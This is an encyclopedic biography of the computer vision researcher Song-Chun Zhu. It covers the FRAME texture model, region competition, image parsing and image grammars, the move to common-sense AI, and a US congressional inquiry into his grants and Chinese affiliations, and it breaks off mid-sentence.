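# Song-Chun Zhu: from computer vision research at Harvard and UCLA to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

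## Education and first image models: Hefei, Harvard and David Mumford, 1986 to 1998

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯) is a Chinese computer scientist and applied mathematician who works on computer vision, the field of building programs that interpret images and video. Peking University's official curriculum vitae, *Song-Chun Zhu*, lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei in 1991 and a doctorate from Harvard in 1996. Zhu then held short posts at Brown and Stanford before becoming an assistant professor at Ohio State University in 1998. Zhu moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2002, shared the 2003 Marr Prize, the field's leading best-paper award, for a method of parsing images, and became a full professor in 2006. In 2020 Zhu returned to China as a chair professor at Peking University and director of the new, state-backed Beijing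 Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. In 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn attention to large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next), Zhu called on China to make AGI a strategic goal.

### Marr's programme and Mumford's group

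Zhu grew up in Ezhou, in Hubei province, where news of chess-playing computers prompted a first interest in artificial intelligence. As an undergraduate in Hefei, Zhu was more strongly influenced by *Vision*, a book by the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982, after Marr's death at 35. Marr treated seeing as a computation that turns the two-dimensional pattern of light on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world.

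Marr held that such a system needs explaining at three levels. In depth perception with two eyes, for example, the computational level is the task of recovering distance from two slightly different views. The algorithmic level is how the system represents the views and matches points between them. The physical level is the neurons or circuits that carry out the procedure. *Computer Vision* (Zhu and Wu 2023), a textbook Zhu wrote with the UCLA statistician Ying Nian Wu, stresses that the first two levels can be studied without settling the third, which lets computer scientists work on vision. Marr also proposed that vision proceeds in stages. A "primal sketch" records edges, regions and textures, a "2.5D sketch" adds the depth of surfaces from the viewer's position, and a 3D model then describes the objects independently of where the viewer stands.

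Much of the mathematics for this plan was still missing. Zhu and Wu list several tools that Marr did not have, including generative models, which are probability models of how images arise and can be used to produce new images as well as interpret given ones. The group Zhu joined at Harvard in 1992 was working to supply that mathematics. David Mumford, who led the group and supervised Zhu's doctorate, had won a Fields Medal for algebraic geometry before turning to vision.

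Mumford's group treated seeing as statistical inference because an image underdetermines the scene behind it. A dark patch in a photograph may be a shadow, a stain or a hole. To choose between them a program has to combine the image with some knowledge of which scenes are common, and Bayes' rule states how:

$$P(W \mid I) \propto P(I \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here $I$ is the image and $W$ an interpretation of it. The left side is the posterior probability, that is, how probable the interpretation is once the image has been seen. It grows with the likelihood $P(I \mid W)$, how well the interpretation accounts for the image, and with the prior $P(W)$, how probable the interpretation was beforehand. Geiger and Yuille (1991), in *A Common Framework for Image Segmentation*, gave two reasons for working this way: the probability distributions put a method's assumptions in the open, and the same approach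 extends to most other problems of early vision. (Alan Yuille was then at Harvard and became one of Zhu's main collaborators.)

Writing down the probabilities that the rule requires is hard, and so is finding the best interpretation among a vast number of candidates. Zhu's 1996 thesis, on segmentation, texture and object recognition, dealt with both problems. The texture model FRAME came out of work on the first problem, and region competition came out of work on the second.

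### FRAME: a probability model of texture

Textures such as grass, bark and brickwork have no fixed layout, yet people recognise them at a glance. In 1962 the psychologist Béla Julesz suggested that perception relies on statistics of pixel brightness taken two, three or more pixels at a time, but the quantity of data becomes unmanageable beyond pairs. By the 1990s researchers were taking two separate approaches. Those who used filters could classify textures well but had no principled way to combine the filters' outputs into one model. Statisticians had probability models called Markov random fields, in which each pixel depends only on its neighbours, but these usually covered neighbourhoods of three pixels or less, too small for most real textures.

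Zhu, Wu and Mumford joined the two in a model called FRAME, short for "filters, random fields and maximum entropy". They introduced it in a 1996 conference paper, *FRAME*, and set out the full theory in *Filters, Random Fields and Maximum Entropy (FRAME)* (1998).

The procedure starts from one sample image of the texture. A filter is a small pattern of weights that the program slides across the image, and its response at each position measures how closely the patch there resembles the pattern. The set of filters included some for spots of several sizes and others for stripes at six widths and six orientations, which resemble the shapes that cells in the visual system respond to.

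For each filter, the program then records a histogram of how often each strength of response occurs over the whole image, discarding where the responses occurred. Two arguments justified discarding the locations. First, according to a theorem in the 1998 article, the histograms of all possible linear filters together determine the texture's probability distribution completely. The theorem is of little practical help by itself, because it would require infinitely many filters, each as large as the image. Second, people find it hard to tell two uniform textures apart when a bank of filters gives similar histograms for both. A modest set of filters, in these experiments smaller than 33 by 33 pixels, may therefore be enough for a human eye.

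Many probability distributions would reproduce the same few histograms. Zhu, Wu and Mumford took the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of randomness, on the ground that any other choice would add regularities for which the sample gives no evidence. The solution has the form

$$p(I)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big\{-\sum_{v}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{K}\lambda^{(\alpha)}\big(I^{(\alpha)}(v)\big)\Big\}$$

where $I^{(\alpha)}(v)$ is the response of filter $\alpha$ at pixel $v$, $K$ is the number of filters, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each $\lambda^{(\alpha)}$ is a curve that assigns a penalty to every possible response of its filter. An image with many heavily penalised responses is improbable.

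No formula gives these curves directly, so the program learns them by trial. It begins with all penalties at zero and an image of pure noise. A procedure called the Gibbs sampler visits pixels at random and redraws the brightness of each according to its probability given the rest of the image. (This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, which explores possibilities by random steps and visits the probable ones more often.) The program compares the histograms of the resulting image with those of the sample and corrects the penalties by

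$$\frac{d\lambda^{(\alpha)}}{dt}=E_p\big[H^{(\alpha)}\big]-H^{(\alpha)}_{\text{obs}}$$

where the first term is the histogram the current model produces and the second is the observed one. If a response turns up too often, its penalty rises. When the histograms agree, the program stops, and the synthetic image serves as a test of the model, since anyone can look at it and judge whether it resembles the original.

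There remains the choice of filters. Zhu, Wu and Mumford (1997), in *Minimax Entropy Principle and Its Application to Texture Modeling*, proved that

$$KL(f,p)=\text{entropy}(p)-\text{entropy}(f)$$

where $f$ is the true distribution of the texture, $p$ is the maximum-entropy model, and $KL$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $f$. The entropy of $f$ is fixed. A set of filters is thus better the more it lowers the entropy of $p$. It sounds contradictory to maximise entropy and then minimise it, but the two operations apply to different choices: with the filters given, one takes the most random model that fits, and among sets of filters one prefers the set that leaves least randomness. Comparing all sets is impossible, so the program adds one filter at a time. In the 1998 experiments it picked the filter whose histogram differed most between the synthetic image and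 the real one, as a stand-in for the largest drop in entropy.

Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the filters on a one-dimensional "texture", a row of pixels with a bright pulse at every eighth pixel. With only a brightness filter, the model produced about the right number of pulses but scattered them irregularly. Adding a filter that sums eight adjacent pixels made the synthetic signal almost identical to the original. Another experiment tested whether using whole histograms of filter responses improved on the usual Gaussian models, which kept only the mean and variance. Zhu and colleagues imposed a non-Gaussian histogram with the same mean and variance as a Gaussian model's, and the resulting signals had visibly more specific structure. Real images also have non-Gaussian histograms, and Zhu and colleagues wrote in the 1997 article that the outliers in one of them "are perceptual features,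 not noise!"

The model needed some 27 billion arithmetic operations for a texture of 128 by 128 pixels, which took about a day on a Sun workstation of the time. In this form, it covered only textures that look the same throughout the image. According to the 1998 article, too many filters fitted to a single sample can constrain the model more than the texture warrants.

FRAME is now mostly of historical interest as a tool. Graphics programmers found that copying and stitching patches of the sample was far quicker, and neural networks later took over image synthesis. Zhu and Wu, however, describe FRAME as a predecessor of the energy-based model. Both give each image a score and assign higher probabilities to lower scores, but modern energy-based models use a deep network that learns its own filters instead of a hand-made bank.

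### Region competition

Segmentation means dividing an image into regions that each belong to one object or surface. In 1985, before Zhu arrived, Mumford and the mathematician Jayant Shah proposed choosing the division that minimises a penalty for uneven brightness inside regions plus a penalty for the length of their boundaries. Other researchers used "snakes", elastic curves that move until they settle on an edge, or region growing, which starts from a seed pixel and adds similar neighbours. A snake depends on the image close to the curve and can miss an edge further away. Region growing uses more of the image, but the basic method does nothing to keep the outline smooth.

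Zhu and Yuille (1996), in *Region competition*, derived an algorithm with features of both from a single quantity to minimise. In the notation of Brox and Weickert (2004), in *Level Set Based Image Segmentation with Multiple Regions*, this energy is

$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{\nu}{2}\int_{\Gamma_i}ds-\int_{\Omega_i}\log p_i\,dx+\lambda\Big)$$

The image has $N$ regions; $\Omega_i$ is the area of region $i$ and $\Gamma_i$ is its boundary. The first term adds energy in proportion to boundary length, at a rate $\nu$ that is halved because two regions share each stretch of boundary. The second term measures fit by raising the energy when pixels are improbable under their region's own probability model of brightness, $p_i$. The third term adds a constant $\lambda$ for each region, which is unrelated to the curves in FRAME. Without some penalty for boundaries and regions, the program could improve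 the fit by cutting the image into ever smaller pieces.

Up to a constant, this energy is the negative logarithm of a posterior probability, so the segmentation with the lowest energy is the most probable. The fit term comes from the likelihood, and the two penalties come from the prior. The energy can also be read as a code length, in which case the best segmentation is the one that allows the shortest description of the image.

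To lower the energy, the program moves the boundaries. Where regions A and B meet at a point $x$, the boundary moves outward from A with speed

$$\log\frac{p_A(I(x))}{p_B(I(x))}-\nu\kappa$$

A negative value moves it back into A. The logarithm compares how well the two regions account for the pixel at $x$. The curvature $\kappa$ is positive where A bulges into B, so the last term flattens bulges.

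For example, a pixel on the boundary might have brightness 120, where region A has mean brightness 100 and region B has mean brightness 150. Both regions have Gaussian (bell-curve) models with a standard deviation of 10. Kadir and Brady (2003) identify Gaussian models as the standard choice in *Unsupervised Non-Parametric Region Segmentation Using Level Sets*. Leaving out a constant common to both, the log-likelihood is $-(120-100)^2/(2\cdot 10^2)=-2$ under A and $-(120-150)^2/(2\cdot 10^2)=-4.5$ under B. The difference of 2.5 means that the brightness is about twelve times as probable under A's model as under B's. A takes the pixel unless the boundary smoothness term $\nu\kappa$ exceeds 2.5. With $\nu=10$, A would have to bulge into B more sharply than a circle four pixels in radius for that to happen.

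As pixels move from one region to another, the regions' means and deviations change, so the program re-estimates them and moves the boundaries again. It merges two neighbouring regions if that lowers the energy. Zhu and Yuille's method is guaranteed to converge, but only to a local minimum, a division that no small change improves. A different starting point can therefore lead to a worse result. This was the method's main practical weakness, and it is inherent in moving boundaries step by step when the energy has many local minima.

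The earlier conference version of *Region Competition*, Zhu, Lee and Yuille (1995), had Tai Sing Lee as an additional author and was Zhu's first paper at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). In 2013 it won the Helmholtz Prize, the conference's test-of-time award for papers published at least ten years earlier. Xu et al. (2005) had already described region competition as widely adopted, and Brox and Weickert credited its energy with unifying many existing approaches to segmentation.

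Much of the later work kept the energy but minimised it differently. Kadir and Brady replaced the lists of region members with level sets, which represent a boundary as the zero line of a function over the whole image, so that regions can split or join without special bookkeeping. They also dropped the assumption of Gaussian brightness. To reduce the dependence on the starting point, Brox and Weickert's program began with a coarse copy of the image, split it in two, and kept splitting as long as the energy fell. It still could not guarantee the best division. Zhu and the student Zhuowen Tu instead used random jumps between whole segmentations. *Image Segmentation by Data Driven Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Tu et al., 2001) included region competition as one component of that search.

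Neural networks that learn from images in which people have outlined the objects have since replaced all of these methods for most purposes. They can learn that a shirt and a face belong to one person despite differing in brightness. A program has to learn this from examples or have it built in, and no refinement of the energy could supply it. Specialised methods still use region competition as one component. *Geodesics with Unified Tangent-constrained Priors and Curvature Regularization* (2026), for instance, uses region competition's comparison of likelihoods, with mixtures of Gaussians for the brightness of object and background, to help steer a curve around an object's outline.

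## Ohio State and UCLA: image parsing, the Marr Prize and the turn to common sense, 1998 to 2020

Zhu held a post in computer science and cognitive science at Ohio State, and joined UCLA in 2002 as an associate professor of statistics and computer science. There Zhu set up and directed the Center for Vision, Cognition, Learning and Autonomy (VCLA). Zhu's curriculum vitae at Peking University lists two terms, in 2012 and 2019, as general chair of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main meetings. In 2017 Zhu founded DMAI, a Los Angeles start-up, to develop a single platform for "cognitive" AI.

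Zhu's research in these years started from two shortcomings of region competition. The method could get stuck on a poor division of the image, and even when the division was good, it did not identify what each region showed. A program could separate a pale oval from a dark background but could not recognize the oval as a face.

### Image parsing

Researchers at the time mostly treated segmentation, the detection of objects and their recognition as separate jobs for separate programs. Detectors were fast, but a detector judges one patch of the image at a time, and nothing prevents two of them from giving incompatible answers about the same pixels. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2003), in *Image Parsing*, put the jobs into one program that looks for a single interpretation of the whole image. (The other two members of the team were Yuille and Zhu.)

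The interpretation is a "parsing graph", named by analogy with linguists' tree diagrams of sentences. The whole scene is at the top, and below it are the patterns that make it up, each with the part of the image it accounts for. The patterns are either generic, such as texture and shading, or objects, which in this work meant human faces and text. Each type of pattern has its own generative model, so Bayes' rule assigns a posterior probability to any complete graph. Each pixel belongs to only one pattern, so adding a face to the graph means reassigning pixels from the patterns that previously accounted for them.

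There are far too many possible graphs to check one by one, so the program explores them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It holds one interpretation at a time and proposes a random change to it, such as adding or removing a face or a piece of text, splitting a region, merging two regions, or relabelling a region from texture to shading. Between these jumps, region competition adjusts the boundaries.

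Blind random changes would almost never hit on a face in the right place. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Image Parsing*, the journal version, used quick bottom-up tests of the image to decide which changes to try. If a face detector responds strongly to some patch, the program often proposes a face there. The detector has no authority beyond that, because the program accepts the change from the current interpretation $W$ to a new one $W'$ only with probability

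$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{P(W'\mid I)\;q(W'\to W)}{P(W\mid I)\;q(W\to W')}\right)$$

Here $q(W\to W')$ is the probability of proposing the change, and $q(W'\to W)$ is the probability of proposing to undo it. Statisticians call this the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector responds to a patch of wall, so the program proposes a face there with probability 0.2 and would propose removing it with probability 0.05. If the face makes the whole interpretation eight times as probable, the fraction is $8\times 0.05/0.2=2$, and the program always accepts the proposal. If the face makes the interpretation only a tenth as probable, the fraction is $0.1\times 0.05/0.2=0.025$, and the program accepts one such proposal in forty. The two $q$ terms correct for how often the program proposes each change. Without them, faces would accumulate wherever the detector responded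 most often, whether or not they fit the image.

The rule also needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the constant that makes them all sum to one, which nobody could compute, cancels out. Because the program sometimes accepts a change for the worse, it can escape local minima like those that trapped region competition. If every jump can be reversed and the program can reach every interpretation, it will in the long run visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. This guarantee sets no limit on how long that takes, and a real program has to stop at some point and report the best interpretation it has found.

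Tu and colleagues tried the program on photographs of complicated city scenes. In a later version of *Image Parsing*, they reported that knowledge of objects improved segmentation where brightness alone was ambiguous, and that the generic patterns improved detection by accounting for shadows and for things that partly hid an object. A face half in shadow, for example, fits a model of faces badly unless another part of the interpretation accounts for the dark half. They presented these gains through examples, which show that segmentation and detection can correct each other but are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary photographs. The program also left most of a street as unnamed regions, because the only objects it modeled were faces and text.

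### One Marr Prize or three

The 2003 paper won the Marr Prize, which ICCV awards every two years. Inria's *ICCV 2003 Marr Prize* records that three papers shared the prize that year and that the committee gave no honourable mentions because there were so many winners. One of the other two papers was on detecting pedestrians from their motion and appearance, and the other was on rendering new views of a scene from photographs.

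Zhu has won the Marr Prize once, in 2003. His curriculum vitae lists that prize and two "honorary nominations", one in 1999 for work on texture with Ying Nian Wu and one in 2007 for modelling objects with Wu and others. The conference's official list, IEEE Computer Society's *ICCV Paper Awards*, names papers by other people as the winners in both years. The technology site IT之家 wrote in *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026) that Zhu had won three times, evidently counting the nominations as prizes.

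### A grammar for images

Faces and text are a small part of what people recognise. *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (Zhu and Mumford, 2007) puts the number of object categories at 3,000 or more, and objects within many of these categories vary widely. A chair, for example, may have four legs, three legs or a pedestal. Making a separate template for every design would be impractical, so Zhu and Mumford proposed describing objects as linguists describe sentences, with a limited set of parts and rules for combining them.

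King-Sun Fu and others had worked on picture grammars in the 1960s and 1970s, but they had no reliable way to get from raw pixels to the symbols that the rules operated on. The computers of the time were another obstacle, and Takeo Kanade recalled having 64K of memory. Zhu and Mumford thought picture grammars were worth trying again because researchers now had better models of image fragments, the search methods of image parsing, and large collections of annotated images.

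They wrote the grammar as an And-Or graph. An And-node splits a thing into parts, all of which must be present. An Or-node lists alternatives, of which an actual object has one. The leaves are small pieces of image, and horizontal links between nodes represent relations such as relative position or size. To interpret an image, a program picks one branch at every Or-node it reaches, which produces the image's parse graph.

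One of their examples is a clock, which a reading group at the University of British Columbia included in its slides. In simplified form, the clock is an And-node with hands, numerals and a frame, each of which is an Or-node. The probabilities below are again invented.

| Or-node | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Hands | two (0.6), three (0.3), none (0.1) |
| Numerals | Arabic (0.5), Roman (0.3), none (0.2) |
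| Frame | ring (0.9), none (0.1) |

The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of its choices. For a clock with two hands, Roman numerals and a ring it is

$$0.6\times 0.3\times 0.9=0.162$$

Eight alternatives give $3\times 3\times 2=18$ designs, whose probabilities sum to one. The advantage grows quickly as the graph gets deeper. Zhu and Mumford describe a graph with two levels of each kind of node and three branches at every node. It has 81 leaves and yields 531,441 configurations, though some may repeat. Learning the probabilities is simple if people have marked the parts in a set of images, since the best estimate for each branch is how often it occurs. If 60 of 100 annotated clocks have two hands, that branch gets a probability of 0.6.

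The simple product treats the choices as independent and ignores where the parts are. It would give the same 0.162 to a clock with its hands lying outside the ring. To prevent this, Zhu and Mumford added penalties for improbable relations between parts. In outline, the probability of a parse graph $G$ becomes

$$p(G)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big\{-\sum_{j}\lambda(\gamma_j)-\sum_{(i,k)}\lambda(\omega_i,\omega_k)\Big\}$$

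where $\gamma_j$ is the $j$-th choice, $\lambda(\gamma_j)$ is minus the logarithm of its probability, and $\lambda(\omega_i,\omega_k)$ is the penalty for the relation between the linked parts $\omega_i$ and $\omega_k$. Without the second sum, this is the simple product again. The form is that of the texture model FRAME, and Zhu and Mumford proposed learning the penalties by the same minimax entropy principle.

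The grammar also helps a program find things that a detector would miss. In a kitchen photograph, one program first detected four rectangles, like those formed by cupboard doors and tiles. These activated rules for common arrangements, such as a grid or the faces of a box, which the program used to predict where more rectangles should be. It then checked the predictions against the image. The program could find some faint or mostly hidden rectangles only in this way, and prediction raised the recognition rate considerably.

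Zhu and Mumford also expected to need only about 20 to 100 training examples per category, because categories share parts and a program can recombine those parts into objects it was never shown. They cited experiments in which adding such synthetic examples improved recognition of object categories by over 15 per cent.

Training with so few examples still took a good deal of human labour. People had to decide which parts a clock has and mark them in the training images. Zhu had set up an institute in China, Lotus Hill, partly for annotation on this scale. Zhu and Mumford acknowledged that research had made little progress on learning the structure of the graph itself. This proved a serious disadvantage against neural networks, which learn their intermediate features from data.

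### What an image does not show

Zhu and his student Yibiao Zhao then applied the grammar to indoor scenes. *Image Parsing via Stochastic Scene Grammar* used it to recover the three-dimensional layout of a room from an image, along with the furniture, windows and doors. Rooms raised a new difficulty because people furnish them for a purpose. Two kitchens may have almost no shapes or colours in common, but both are kitchens because someone can cook there.

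In the slides *小时浅谈人工智能*, Zhu dates the turn to cognitive science and common sense to 2010. The home page at UCLA lists workshops on "Function, Physics, Intent and Causality" alongside the CVPR conferences of 2014, 2015 and 2017, and utility later became a fifth topic. All five concern facts about a scene that have to be inferred:

- *Function* is what people can do with a place or an object. A VCLA program fitted imagined human postures into a reconstructed room to find where someone could sit or work.
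- *Physics* includes support and stability. If an interpretation leaves a lamp hanging in mid-air, the program has missed whatever holds it up.
- *Intention* covers what people are attending to and what they mean to do next. In one test a program watched a person from a fixed camera and estimated what that person was looking at. A small camera in the person's glasses supplied the comparison, and the two views matched closely.
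- *Causality* links actions to changes of state, such as water coming to the boil.
- *Utility* is the value that people place on one state over another.

The group tried to measure utility in an experiment on chairs. Zhu placed seven kinds of seat in an office and a laboratory and ranked them by how often students chose each one when they came in. Yixin Zhu and Chenfanfu Jiang, then doctoral students, simulated a human body in different postures on the seats and calculated the forces on six parts of the body. From the ranking and the forces, they estimated a curve for each body part relating force to discomfort. A good seat keeps the force on all six parts in the range that causes little discomfort.

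The curves apply to any seat, whatever it looks like, if a program can simulate the forces. A classifier trained on pictures of chairs does not measure comfort in this way. But the evidence came from the habits of students in two rooms. People also choose seats for reasons unrelated to force, such as being close to a colleague, and the simulation would count these as choices about comfort. Zhu noted that preferences also vary from person to person, since someone with a bad back may prefer a hard chair.

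### "Small data, big task"

In late 2017 Zhu published a long essay in Chinese about the state of AI, based on lectures to researchers and students. It circulated widely. By then the press treated AI as almost synonymous with "deep learning", the training of neural networks with many layers, and Zhu spent much of the essay attacking that view.

Zhu contrasted a parrot with a crow. The parrot repeats phrases without connecting them to the world, and Zhu put the chatbots of 2017 in the same class. The crow, a wild one that researchers had filmed in Japan, could not crack nuts, so it dropped them on a road for cars to run over. Collecting them in traffic was dangerous, so the crow began perching on a wire above a pedestrian crossing, where it could drop a nut and wait for the cars to stop. Nobody had trained it on labelled examples, and it could not have learned from a fatal mistake. By Zhu's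 figures, its brain is less than a hundredth the size of a human brain and uses 0.1 to 0.2 watts.

Zhu called the prevailing method "big data for small tasks". Researchers choose one narrow task, such as recognising faces, define a score for it and fit a network to a very large set of labelled examples. He objected that such a network will not transfer to other tasks and cannot explain its answers, because it was not trained to do either. He also complained that information in these networks flowed only upward from the pixels, without the predictions that a grammar sends back down. His alternative was "small data for big tasks", in which a system would learn from few examples, be shaped by the many tasks it has to carry out, and use knowledge of physics and causes to fill the gaps.

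The essay's best evidence was a tool experiment that Yixin Zhu, Zhao and Song-Chun Zhu had published in 2015. Their program was shown one person choosing a hammer and cracking a nut. Given a new set of objects without a hammer, it chose a wooden table leg and worked out where to grip it and how to swing it. For shovelling earth, its first and second choices were a shovel and a brush among ordinary tools, and a pan and a cup among household objects. It could also rank a collection of stones.

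The program transferred what it learned from a single demonstration to new cases, which image classifiers of the time could not match. But it needed more information than the demonstration provided, and the researchers supplied this by building in a physical simulation and a model of how people move. Zhu similarly conceded that the crow's inborn abilities came from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which one could regard as a very long course of training on data. If so, large-scale training might be a way to acquire common sense, and the dispute is then about how best to acquire it.

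*Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), by Yixin Zhu, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues, made the same case to English-speaking readers. The title refers to cosmology, where visible matter makes up only about 5 per cent of the universe. Zhu had long used the same proportion as an analogy for vision, with 5 per cent of understanding coming from the pixels and 95 per cent from inference, though nobody had measured it. The paper named function, physics, intent, causality and utility as the core of human common sense and called for a single system that could use them to "solve a wide range of tasks with little training data." It reviewed separate models for tool use, planning, inferring utilities and learning from other people, which supported the individual components, but the single system remained a goal.

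Deep networks had already overtaken hand-built structure on the benchmarks most vision researchers used. In 2012 one called AlexNet won the ImageNet object-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Image parsing also moved to deep networks. *Learning deep representations for semantic image parsing*, a 2018 survey by Huang, Peng and colleagues, focused on them and listed the 2003 Marr Prize paper in its references next to Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines individual objects. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more generally that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that general methods using more computing power repeatedly overtake those programs.

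The case against Zhu's view became stronger soon after *Dark, Beyond Deep* appeared. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model trained on about 300 billion word fragments. It could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples or none. Zhu had paired big data with small tasks, but GPT-3 combined big data with many tasks, and later models did so with images as well. The claim that networks trained this way must remain narrow has not held up.

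Zhu's point about the amount of data has held up better, since neither a crow nor a child needs anything like 300 billion word fragments. The group did not reject neural networks outright. In 2020 Zhu shared a workshop prize with Qing Li and others for a system in which a network recognised handwritten symbols, a grammar arranged them into a formula and a symbolic program calculated the result. Researchers still use the "dark matter" comparison for abilities that AI lacks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), on how to measure what AI misses, cites the 2020 paper.

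## US grants, posts in China and the congressional inquiry

US government agencies paid for much of Zhu's research at UCLA. During the same years he founded an institute in China and, according to members of Congress, joined a Chinese state programme for recruiting scientists. In 2023, three years after Zhu moved to Beijing, a *Newsweek* investigation led two committees of the House of Representatives to ask why the grants had continued.

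### The Lotus Hill Institute

Zhu founded the Lotus Hill Institute in Ezhou in 2005 to produce annotated images for the image grammar. Yao, Yang and Wu describe it in *Image Parsing with Stochastic Grammar* as an independent non-profit institute with a full-time annotation team. The annotators traced each object's outline, sketched the lines inside it, such as the folds in a shirt, and divided it into named parts. They drew the first examples of a category largely by hand. The software stored these as templates in an And-Or graph and fitted them to similar objects in later images, which made the work much faster.

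*Introduction to a Large-Scale General Purpose Ground Truth Database* (Yao, Yang and Zhu, 2007) reports that the database held 636,748 images and video frames by 2007. Of these, 587,391 were video frames in a set intended for surveillance tasks, and fewer than 50,000 were separate pictures. The total overstates the database's variety because successive frames of a video are often nearly identical. The project's funding included two grants from China's 863 programme for high technology and two from the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

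The US National Science Foundation (NSF) knew about the institute from the start. The Grantome grant record *U.S.-China Workshop on Computer Vision* lists $33,000 to UCLA for a workshop at Lotus Hill in September 2005, where researchers from both countries were to discuss a common format for annotated images. In 2007 the NSF awarded UCLA another $459,674 over four years for work on recognising objects with the image grammar. The grant's public summary describes the image database as a collaboration with Lotus Hill and mentions surveillance, autonomous vehicles and help for blind people as possible uses.

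UCLA publicised the connection too. *Teaching Computers to See* (DeRose, 2017), an article in the university's *College Report*, described both the founding of Lotus Hill and Zhu's grants from the Pentagon and the NSF. On a UCLA home page, Zhu listed summer schools at Lotus Hill in 2005, 2006 and 2008, and two of the institute's researchers, Benjamin Yao and Tianfu Wu, gave both Lotus Hill and UCLA as their affiliations. The institute was therefore public knowledge, but only the US grant applications could show whether Zhu reported its Chinese funding in each of them.

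### Pentagon grants and Chinese appointments

In the 2010s the Pentagon became by far the largest funder of Zhu's research. The Office of Naval Research, which had given him a young investigator award in 2001, funded two Multidisciplinary University Research Initiatives, which are grants for teams from several universities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for further projects. The amounts below come from a 2016 article in UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, and the dates of the naval programmes come from the Peking University curriculum vitae. Qi, Xu and colleagues acknowledged the last DARPA award in *Scene-centric Joint Parsing of Cross-view Videos* (2017).

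| Period | Funder | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | Office of Naval Research | Scene understanding | $20 million, together with the programme that followed |
| 2016–2021 | Office of Naval Research | Visual commonsense reasoning | Included above |
| From 2011, four years | DARPA | Answering questions about video | Up to $6.23 million |
| Four years, to 2019 | DARPA | Collaboration between people and robots | $5.23 million |
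| From 2017 | DARPA | Explainable AI | Not stated |

DARPA gave the first of its grants to nine teams, and according to the Daily Bruin only Zhu's laboratory completed the task. The stated amounts add up to about $31.5 million, while the newspaper put the decade's total at nearly $35 million in "joint research grants".

UCLA led both naval programmes jointly with other universities. For the first, it listed twelve researchers at seven universities, including Fei-Fei Li at Stanford, Jitendra Malik at Berkeley and Joshua Tenenbaum at MIT. The second included five other American universities and four British ones. The British government paid for the British share, according to the University of Glasgow's *Funding for research to improve robots’ ability to recognise surroundings* (2015). Agencies normally pay such grants to universities, which spend them on salaries, students and equipment. As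 principal investigator, Zhu directed the research and had a large say in the spending, but the totals were not his income. The totals also do not show how the money was divided between the UCLA laboratory and its partners.

Zhu joined the Thousand Talents Plan in 2010, according to a letter from the House committees that The Washington Times (2024) quoted. The Chinese government had started the plan in 2008 to recruit scientists working abroad. Some members moved to China, and others kept their foreign jobs and worked in China for part of the year.

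*Newsweek* also reported that Zhu had a post at a Beijing university whose main purpose was to support military research. *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Stoff*, prepared for a House Science subcommittee in March 2025, names the university as the Beijing Institute of Technology and describes Zhu's position there as a talent programme appointment. The university is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry. Stoff worked for the US government for 18 years, much of that time on Chinese acquisition of technology, and now runs a research security non-profit.

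This identification is credible because Stoff examined Zhu's affiliations while in government, but he gave no job title, dates or salary and attached no contract. Zhu's curriculum vitae at Peking University lists neither this post nor Lotus Hill among his appointments, though people omit part-time posts for many reasons.

The terms of such an appointment matter more than its title. In another case, Stoff described the contracts of a climate scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US federal agency. They required the scientist to work in China for two months a year, bring researchers chosen by the Chinese side into the American laboratory, and credit the Chinese institution as the main affiliation on papers. Similar terms in Zhu's contract would have conflicted with running a laboratory on federal grants, while a contract for occasional lectures would have been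 a much smaller concern. No public document shows which kind of contract he had.

While at UCLA, Zhu gave up part of a grant from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. The Information reported in December 2018 that he had received a third of the $450,000 grant. Zhu said he did not want the rest because of the controversy around the company. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, that same month at the request of the US.

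### The *Newsweek* investigation and the House inquiry

*How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions* (Tatlow, 2023), the print version of a *Newsweek* investigation published online on 1 November, reported that the US government had awarded at least $30 million in grants for research that Zhu led. Pentagon funding had continued while Zhu built up his connections in China. In 2021, the year after Zhu left UCLA, the Office of Naval Research awarded two more grants, worth $1.2 million, to a project he had led.

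The overall figure is plausible, since the Daily Bruin had published a higher one seven years earlier. The money from 2021 is harder to interpret. The second naval programme was due to run until that year, so the Navy may have been paying for the end of that work. In any case, the grants went to a project Zhu had previously led, so they do not show that he was paid in Beijing.

*Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) summarises the replies *Newsweek* obtained from the Pentagon and the NSF. The Pentagon said that the grants involved many researchers and that international collaboration benefits research. The first point is correct, as the lists of partners show, but it does not address whether the Pentagon should have looked into the affiliations of the person in charge. The NSF said it had become aware of risks from Zhu's foreign affiliations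 "near the end range" of his funding. That cannot be true of Lotus Hill, where the NSF had paid for a workshop in 2005, but it may well be true of the Thousand Talents Plan or the Beijing Institute of Technology.

On 17 January 2024 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which investigates matters concerning the Chinese Communist Party, announced a joint inquiry with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The committees' chairs, Mike Gallagher and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and three subcommittee chairs, all Republicans, wrote to UCLA, the NSF and the Pentagon. They asked all three for:

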